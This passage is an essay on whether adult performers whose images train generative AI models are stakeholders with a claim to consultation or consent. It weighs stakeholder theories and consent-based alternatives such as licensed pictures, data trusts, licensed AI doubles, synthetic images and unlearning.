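In *Strategic Management* (1984), the management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave the best-known definition of a stakeholder: any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. A performer who loses subscribers to generated pornography is affected. Performers as a group can also affect a developer, because a model needs pictures of nude bodies to draw them, though one performer's refusal would make little difference. The definition is so broad that Freeman accepted some companies would have to count terrorists as stakeholders. Meeting it is therefore a reason for a developer to consider performers, but does not show that the developer owes them anything.

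In a 1997 paper, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay most attention to stakeholders with three attributes: the power to make an organisation do what it otherwise wouldn't, a claim that society regards as legitimate, and urgency, meaning that the claim is important to the person making it and cannot wait. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power is "dependent", because it needs someone powerful to take up its cause. Their example is the local residents who relied on the state government and the courts after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989.

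This describes performers well. A woman whose altered scene is spreading online has an urgent claim, but usually no contract with the developer and often no copyright. Meta has to answer the studios suing it over the same kind of films, because a court could make it pay. Powerful allies have sometimes helped performers, as when threats from Visa and Mastercard pushed Pornhub to check consent. But such allies have their own aims, and OnlyFans blamed banks for a ban on explicit content that it later abandoned.

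In this theory, legitimacy depends on what society accepts, so stigma lowers a performer's standing before anyone has considered her complaint. That may be how managers decide whom to consider, but it would be better for them to ask whether her complaint is sound, whatever people think of her job.

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning offer engineers a method for taking human values into account from the start. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, everyone else affected by its use. Designers often forget indirect stakeholders. Medical records systems, for example, have served hospitals and insurers while neglecting patients' privacy.

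One of their case studies involves people in a similar position to those in training data. Researchers put a live view of a public plaza on a large screen in an office to see whether it would do workers as much good as a window. They realised that people crossing the plaza were on the screen without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy. This was true whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them.

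The researchers asked people in the plaza for their opinions without requiring proof that a viewer had recognised them. A developer could survey performers in the same way before training a model. Some performers would be direct as well as indirect stakeholders, because they use AI in their own work. The definition of an indirect stakeholder doesn't fit performers perfectly, since it concerns people affected by a system's use, and a developer uses performers' pictures before the system exists.

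The all-affected principle comes from democratic theory. Its appeal, as Fung and Gray (2024) put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, starts from the problem that a group cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Giving a vote to everyone the decision affects runs into a similar problem, because whom it affects depends on what the voters decide.

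Suppose a vote could settle whether a developer trains on pornography. A yes would affect the performers in the films, while a no might affect mainly the developer's customers. The list of voters has to be drawn up before anyone knows the result. Goodin concluded that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected must therefore cover everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for most decisions means nearly everyone in the world. In this case, that would certainly include the performers, but also people who have never been filmed.

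*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but argues that this reading makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which was its original purpose. An alternative is to give a say only to people whom a decision binds. Performers would then be entitled to vote on a deepfake law in their own country, but not on a company's choice of training data, because that choice affects them but does not bind them.

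### One picture among billions

Suppose a woman posed nude once, years ago, and her picture is one of billions in a training set. Nobody can recognise her in anything the model produces, and removing the picture would change the model too little to measure.

| Test | Is she a stakeholder? |
|---|---|
| Freeman | Doubtful on her own, but yes as part of a group |
| Mitchell, Agle and Wood | Barely, since she has no power and nothing urgent to complain of |
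| Value sensitive design | Yes, but with low priority unless designers consider the whole group |
| All-affected principle, as Goodin reads it | Yes, along with nearly everyone else |

Most of these tests depend on how much the model affects her, which is very little. They account less well for the model's dependence on pictures like hers. Freeman's phrase about people who "can affect" an organisation comes closest, but only if she and the others act together. In the earlier example of 10,000 performers, the group mattered far more than any one member, so it makes more sense to treat her as a member of that group than to measure her claim alone.

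The next problem is how much weight each group should have. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask which interests should count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. They argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. Someone with one holiday photograph online would then have less say than a performer with a thousand scenes.

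People with little at stake could still outweigh the performers if there were enough of them. Imagine that a decision matters 10 points to each of 10,000 performers and a thousandth of a point to each of 100 million people with holiday photographs online. Each group has 100,000 points in total, so the two could cancel each other out. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* suggests avoiding this by counting only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That would probably exclude the people with holiday photographs. The woman who posed once has a better case for inclusion, because control over a sexual picture of oneself is plausibly part of self-determination.

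### Why one person's consent doesn't settle it

The claims discussed so far belong to people whose pictures a developer used. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the law neglects another group, the people on whom a company uses what it has learned. In her main example, privacy activists reported in 2018 that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups access to photographs of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos to develop tattoo-recognition software.

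Viljoen imagines a prisoner, Adam, whose tattoo is photographed for a database. The software links the tattoo to a gang, and the police later detain another man, Ben, because he has the same one. Stronger rights for Adam would have protected both men, because he would probably have refused to be included, and his picture could not then have been used against Ben.

In her second version, Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts a picture of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to everything and approves of the result, but the police still detain Ben, and nobody asked for Ben's consent.

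Viljoen calls the relationship between Adam and the company vertical, and the one between Adam and Ben horizontal. Most data law concerns vertical relationships, but she argues that companies collect so much data because of horizontal ones, which let them learn from some people how to predict or influence others. The company sells its ability to draw conclusions about people like Ben, so the effect on him is part of its business, unlike pollution, which a factory owner would gladly get rid of. In a shorter essay for the LPE Project, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she adds that even ideal consent, given in return for a wage, would not solve this problem. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable.

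Suppose a performer agrees, on excellent terms, to license her scenes for training an image model. Someone then uses the model to make a fake nude from a teacher's photograph, and a studio uses it to replace a second performer who had refused to license anything. The first performer did consent, but she could not consent for the teacher or the second performer.

One of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) thought a model trained with consent was more ethical than one trained on stolen art. But not all the interviewees thought better consent would settle their objections, and interviewees also worried about AI making it easier to exploit artists.

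Viljoen's theory supports including the teacher and the second performer more strongly than it supports including Jennifer, whose pictures trained the model. Ben would have the same complaint wherever the company had got its data, whereas Jennifer's complaint is that the body came from her. A developer that listened only to people affected by its outputs could leave her out again, so her claim has to rest on the use of her pictures as well. The comparison between Ben and the teacher is also loose, because police act on an inference about Ben from his tattoo, while an app that undresses the teacher uses general information about bodies and makes no inference about her.

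### Being weighed, being consulted and holding a veto

Calling performers stakeholders leaves open how much say they should have. A developer can weigh their interests without speaking to them, as a road planner might consider future residents. It can consult them, asking what they want but keeping the decision for itself. Or they can hold a veto, so the developer needs their agreement to go ahead.

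Ungless complained that researchers had not even weighed performers' interests. Weighing them is the least anyone should do, and it requires no meeting, representative or register of names. But researchers may guess those interests wrongly, as with credit, so consultation is better where it is safe. It also has to happen early. Bird and colleagues say that participation should not be an afterthought, and warn that inequalities can persist within a consultation. They add that opt-outs rely on people knowing how their data is used. One artist in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* didn't trust developers to respect an opt-out.

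The case for a veto is strongest when the use concerns one particular person. A performer should be able to refuse a personalised model of herself or a face swap of her scene, whatever other performers think. She also has a reasonable case for being allowed to keep her own sexual pictures out of a general model. Letting her stop the whole model would be much harder to justify, since one person could then overrule everyone else, including performers who wanted to take part.

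An organisation could negotiate minimum pay and conditions for all performers, but if Benn is right that nobody can agree to pornography on another person's behalf, its agreement would have to leave each performer free to refuse the use of her pictures.

### Objections to including performers

Friedman and colleagues admit that for some designs, every human being could probably count as an indirect stakeholder. They suggest giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. Adult performers qualify when the decision is whether to train on pornography, while the general public has a stronger claim when the decision is whether to train on the web at all. This rule is workable, but it leaves the developer to judge who is strongly affected. A regulator would be a better judge, because a developer saves money by keeping the list short.

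In practice, neither the Free Speech Coalition nor ESWA can speak for all performers. Someone who left the industry ten years ago may belong to no organisation, and people forced into a film may want nothing to do with either group. But we accept imperfect representation elsewhere. Most Hollywood actors did not vote on their union's 2026 contract, and it still took effect. However, the union's members can vote out its leaders, so it is a poor model for an informal panel of performers.

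This problem may be decisive if the representatives can bind people who never chose them. It matters less if a developer only wants to learn what it has overlooked, because it can ask several organisations, as well as former performers, and let them disagree. The developer should not describe the result as performers' consent.

Taking part in a consultation could also hurt the people it is meant to help. A public hearing might reveal someone's work to her family or employer, or to the police where that work is a crime. ESWA has faced the same problem in research, which it says has often misrepresented sex workers and sometimes harmed them. In response, it published the *Gold Standard Guidelines for Safe and Ethical Sex Work Research in Europe*, based on the principle "nothing about us, without us". A consultation could also protect participants by accepting anonymous evidence or letting a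 trusted organisation pass on its members' views. Anonymity makes it harder to tell whether a submission comes from a performer, but an organisation that knows its members can vouch for them without naming them.

People who want to abolish pornography have a different objection. They may think consulting the industry makes it look respectable, and that discussing better terms assumes the business should continue. They can also point out that the performers most able to attend a meeting are likely to be those the industry has treated best. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is a precedent for excluding an industry, as it requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests.

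But the same treaty distinguishes tobacco workers and growers from the companies, and requires governments to promote other livelihoods for them. Performers' interests also differ from those of studios, particularly over who may license old recordings. Abolishing pornography would not remove existing films from datasets. Someone who thinks those films record abuse has an especially strong reason to want the women in them heard, including those who have left the industry and now regret having performed.

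This doesn't fully answer the abolitionist, who could agree to listen to former performers about old films and still refuse to discuss licensing terms for new ones. A regulator could discuss the two separately, since whether developers should have used existing recordings without asking doesn't depend on whether anyone should make new ones.

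## Could models be built only from people who agreed?

Consulting performers cannot undo scraping that has already happened. A developer that wanted consent could train only on images of people who agreed, use images of invented people, or try to remove unwilling people afterwards.

| Alternative | Who agrees, and to what? | Can they withdraw? | Who is paid? | Who is still affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
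| Licensed pictures | The people shown, to AI training | From later models, if the contract says so | The people shown or a studio | Performers who refused |
| Data trust | Contributors, to chosen research | From later studies | Undecided | People whose lawful pictures a detector blocks |
| Licensed double | One performer, to a replica | Yes, while the company keeps its promise | The performer and the company | People whose pictures trained the underlying model |
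| Invented people | Often nobody | No | Nobody depicted | People whose pictures trained the underlying model |
| Opt-outs and erasure | Nobody in advance | Partly | Nobody | People who never find out |

### Pictures licensed for AI

Researchers can get detailed consent from the people whose pictures they collect. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes FHIBE, a collection for testing whether AI systems treat different groups fairly. Its makers designed the consent process to comply with laws such as the GDPR. The consent forms explain in clear language how the makers will use and disclose the data and what rights participants have over it. The makers also considered payment and safety, and suggest that collections with other purposes could start from the same choices.

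But testing a model takes far fewer pictures than training one. Friedrich and colleagues used 7.94 million to train an experimental model that was small by commercial standards. Commissioning that many nude pictures would be expensive, so a developer would probably turn to studios' archives.

The owner of an archive may not be able to consent on behalf of the people who appear in it. As with the Creative Commons licences that Prabhu and Birhane criticised, clearing the copyright does not settle the rights of the person whose face appears. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) makes the same point. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *AI Is Rewriting the Rules on Likeness*, warns companies against relying on broad words such as "reuse" in older releases.

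Production companies can ask for performers' consent in new contracts. In The Daily Beast's *How Porn Stars Are Fighting Back Against AI*, the performer Penny Barber says she twice found a clause covering AI rights in her contracts. She would sell those rights for $2 million, which she doesn't expect anyone to pay. In every case that performers described to the reporter, the production company removed the clause when asked, but this only helps people who notice the clause and dare to object. The performers asked the outlet not to name the studios because they feared for their careers. A fairer contract would make AI training a separate agreement with its own fee, so that performers could refuse it and still do the shoot.

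Consent can also fail once pictures circulate. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) discusses three older collections of face photographs, JAFFE, CK and FERET, whose makers obtained consent on the condition that users followed certain terms, including a ban on redistribution. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who had criticised the way researchers scrape people's pictures, then exhibited images from these collections without asking the people in them. The paper argues that this breached the original consent, and that anyone who shared the JAFFE pictures on social media unwittingly did the same. JAFFE had relied on an honour code, but a collection of nude pictures would need much tighter control, because a single leaked copy could do lasting damage.

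At least one company, SinfulX AI, says it generates sexual images using pictures licensed from adult performers. It uses them to develop "original" characters rather than copies of one person, according to LLMBase's *AI companion platforms OhChat and SinfulX expand digital twin technology*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. This doesn't establish whether the underlying model was trained only on those pictures. If the company started with an existing general model, most of that model's ability to draw bodies probably came from pictures of people who were never asked.

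### A data trust for nude images

Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust as an alternative source of images for researchers who build nudity detectors. A data trust is an organisation that holds data for its contributors and controls who may use it. People would contribute nude and sexual images to the trust and help govern it. Their consent would be "ongoing", so signing once would not be enough.

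Health researchers have experience with similar arrangements. *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts* (2020) offers guidance from a meeting of fifteen Canadian organisations and initiatives. It cites work on dynamic consent, which lets patients change their permissions as new studies come along.

A trust for nude images could work in much the same way. A contributor would prove her age and identity to the trust, which would store her name separately from her pictures. She might allow research on detecting abuse but not on generating images. A committee that included contributors would consider each research request. Approved researchers would run their software on the trust's own computers and leave with a trained detector but no pictures. They therefore could not print examples or release the dataset, as some researchers whose work Cintaqia and colleagues reviewed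 had done. If the contributor withdrew, the trust would leave her pictures out of later studies.

This is only one possible design, and it has weaknesses. Withdrawal would not change detectors that researchers had already trained. Even if the trust stored names and pictures separately, it would tempt thieves and blackmailers, and many sex workers would hesitate to give it both. Someone would have to pay for security. Paying contributors would be fair and would attract more of them, but it might pressure people who badly needed the money. Volunteers might also differ from the people whose pictures a detector most needs to recognise, such as people filmed by hidden cameras.

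In *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, a set of slides from the same project, McDonald, Qin and colleagues say of scraping that "there is not a better solution right now". They advise researchers not to print or redistribute the pictures, to disclose how they store and delete them, and to use an existing detector where possible. This avoids new scraping, but the existing detector may itself have been trained on scraped nudes, as NudeNet was. A trust could supply a detector trained on pictures of people who consented, which developers could then use to filter sexual pictures out of web data.

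### Licensed doubles

Some performers have licensed AI versions of themselves. Kemp's *‘She never sleeps’* describes OhChat, a site where subscribers pay to exchange messages with these doubles and receive pictures from them. A creator supplies 30 photographs and talks to a bot for half an hour. According to the chief executive, Nic Young, she signs an agreement limiting what the double does, chooses one of four levels of explicitness, receives 80% of the revenue, and can delete the double at any time. If the company keeps these promises, its terms are much better than a standard release. LLMBase reports that the site had grown to 250 creators but it was unclear how anyone would enforce the right to delete.

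Creators sign up for different reasons. Elaina St James, 58, whom Finch interviewed in *OnlyFans Twins*, wants to retire one day and hopes a double can carry on her brand. She is also happy for it to appear in stunts she would not risk herself. AndersonVision reports that Cherie DeVille, another performer, argues that creators should build their own AI businesses because otherwise the technology's makers will "take the lion's share of the money".

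Refusing may not prevent famous performers from being copied. 404 Media found that Riley Reid was one of the most popular characters on amateur chatbot sites, although she had no part in making those bots. If copies will exist anyway, a licence at least brings in some money, but a performer who signs for that reason is choosing under pressure.

The performer's consent also covers only part of the system. Young told Finch that the company starts with an open-source model trained on publicly available images, then adds the creator's own pictures. The person the double resembles has therefore consented, but the many people whose pictures were used to train the model to draw bodies probably have not.

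Agreeing to an AI double also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. In The Conversation's *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences*, the influencer Caryn Marjorie recalls that many of her double's conversations were "so scary that I wouldn’t even want to talk about it". Written limits would help only if the software reliably followed them.

Some performers hoped a licence would also protect them from unauthorised copies. In September 2025 Kiki Daire told MIT Technology Review that she owned her AI because she had a contract with Spicey AI, a site that hosted performers' AI doubles. If anyone else copied her, she said, she would "have a leg to stand on". Spicey AI shut down several months later, and Klein thinks the contract is unlikely to hold up.

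Even before the closure, the contract probably protected Daire less against strangers than she hoped, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Her claim against someone else who copied her would come mainly from the right of publicity, which she has without any contract. The contract could still help show that she sells her likeness and what it is worth. The closure matters more for promises that only Spicey AI had made. Klein does not report what happened to Daire's pictures and her double. If another company acquired them, Daire would need to know whether it had to honour the same terms. A better contract would require the company to delete everything if it closed, and to pay someone independent to check.

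Doubles outside the adult industry are also vulnerable to business failure. Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that the TikTok star Khaby Lame made a $975 million deal involving a company that licensed the rights to his double. Within months, the company's shares lost more than 90% of their value.

### Invented people

Using invented people seems to avoid the need for anyone's consent. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested software meant to protect photographs from nudification, and distributed only pictures of computer-generated, clothed adults. In their ethics statement, they cite Cintaqia and colleagues' findings and say they want to improve protection "without reproducing prior consent violations".

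This choice protected real people from serious harm, because using photographs of real women would have meant making fake nudes of them. But the ethics statement does not discuss whose pictures trained the models that generated the test images. To make the nude images, the researchers used a model from a family whose early versions were trained on LAION's web pictures. Their method therefore avoids undressing a real person, but someone whose body helped to train the model could still object.

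The researchers also appeal to a principle of justice from the Belmont Report, a set of US guidelines for research on people. Under this principle, those who bear the burdens of research should share fairly in its benefits. The researchers apply it to likely victims of nudification, but it could also apply to performers in the training data, who contributed without being asked and gain no particular protection from the result.

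A defender could reply that the model already existed, so using it for a test took nothing more from anyone. That is a good argument for research that may prevent abuse, but it is less convincing for a company that sells generated pornography, because the company profits from the earlier scraping. Synthetic data resolves the objection about training only if the model that made it was trained on pictures of people who consented. If a second model were trained entirely on the first model's pictures, its dataset would contain no photographs of real people, but the bodies in it would still derive from such photographs.

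404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* reports that hundreds of "AI-generated influencers" on Instagram were made by adding generated faces to stolen videos of real models and adult creators. Viewers who thought they had found a harmless alternative to filming people were watching real people who had not agreed to this use of their bodies.

### Taking people out afterwards

An opt-out lets a developer use pictures until someone objects. *So-Fake* (2025) describes a collection of social media images for research on detecting fakes. Its makers got consent from the workers who labelled the pictures but did not ask the people in the public posts for permission. Anyone shown in a picture can ask the makers to remove it and any altered versions made from it. It is good that the rule covers altered versions, but people can use it only if they discover that they are in the collection.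 Removing a picture from a dataset also does not change a model already trained on it.

Filtering removes a whole category of pictures before training. In Friedrich and colleagues' 2026 experiment, even the strictest filter reduced unsafe outputs by only about a third. Filtering may still serve a performer better than that figure suggests, because the developer doesn't train on any of her pictures that the filter catches, even if the model learns to draw nude bodies some other way. But a filter also excludes performers who would have agreed for a fee.

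Concept erasure changes a finished model so that a word or name no longer produces what it used to. *Selective Amnesia* describes retraining a model so that a request for a named celebrity produces someone else. This could help a performer whose stage name produces her likeness, but it wouldn't remove whatever the model had learned from her about bodies in general. Elissa Redmiles, one of Cintaqia's co-authors, said on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and security website, that people need realistic expectations of how much a safeguard protects them individually, as opposed to reducing misuse of one product. If one company erases a performer's name, another company's model may still produce her likeness.

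Machine unlearning aims to produce the model that would have existed if the developer had never used certain pictures, without full retraining. The 2026 tests by Murata and colleagues suggest that it is still unreliable, since their unlearning method often gave a different answer from full retraining about which group of pictures had mattered most. A performer could not easily check that unlearning had worked, because removing her pictures would normally change the output too little for her to notice. She would have to rely on the company or on an auditor with access to its records.

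None of these repairs changes the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) argues that proposals for dealing with fabricated intimate images of adults would mainly regulate large corporate models, and so miss much of the technology people use for abuse. Training new models only on images of people who agreed has the same limitation, because people would still use the old ones.

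### Performers who refuse

Even if developers overcame all these difficulties and trained only on well-paid volunteers, the resulting model could still compete with performers who had refused. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 performers, a model trained on only 1,000 of them would score 0.909 for skill, compared with 0.990 for a model trained on all of them, so the developer would lose only about 8% of the model's skill if nine in ten refused. The 9,000 who refused would face the new competition without receiving anything.

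A model built only from people who agreed could still take customers from those who refused. Arguably, this doesn't wrong them, since a performer who charges less than her colleagues also takes some of their customers and doesn't need their permission. But she can make only so many scenes, and a model has no such limit, so a few people's licences could affect everyone else's income much more than a few cheaper competitors would.

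How much work performers would lose is uncertain. Joralemon (2026), in *The OnlyFans Economy*, argues that as AI makes content almost free to produce, verification of its origin will become scarce. If so, a performer who refused consent could charge for being demonstrably real. This would help performers with loyal subscribers more than newcomers or studio performers whose names few viewers remember. Fortune (2025) is more pessimistic about creators in general, predicting that a flood of avatars unconnected to any real person will draw attention away even from creators who license their own doubles.

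Even if a model were built only from volunteers, someone could still personalise it to imitate a performer who had refused. The volunteers' consent would not cover her, just as it could not cover the teacher in the earlier example based on Viljoen's theory. Protecting both women requires restrictions on what people make with a model and effective remedies when people break them.

Consent-based training would answer the complaint that a developer used a performer's body without asking. It would have kept Jennifer's old videos out of the training data, although someone could still have copied one for a face swap. It would also give willing performers a fee and a contract they could enforce. Protecting the income of those who refuse would take collective rules, such as a levy on generated pornography paid out to all working performers, or limits on when a studio may use AI instead of hiring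 someone. The Hollywood actors' 2026 contract includes one such limit, a ban on replacing strikers with replicas.
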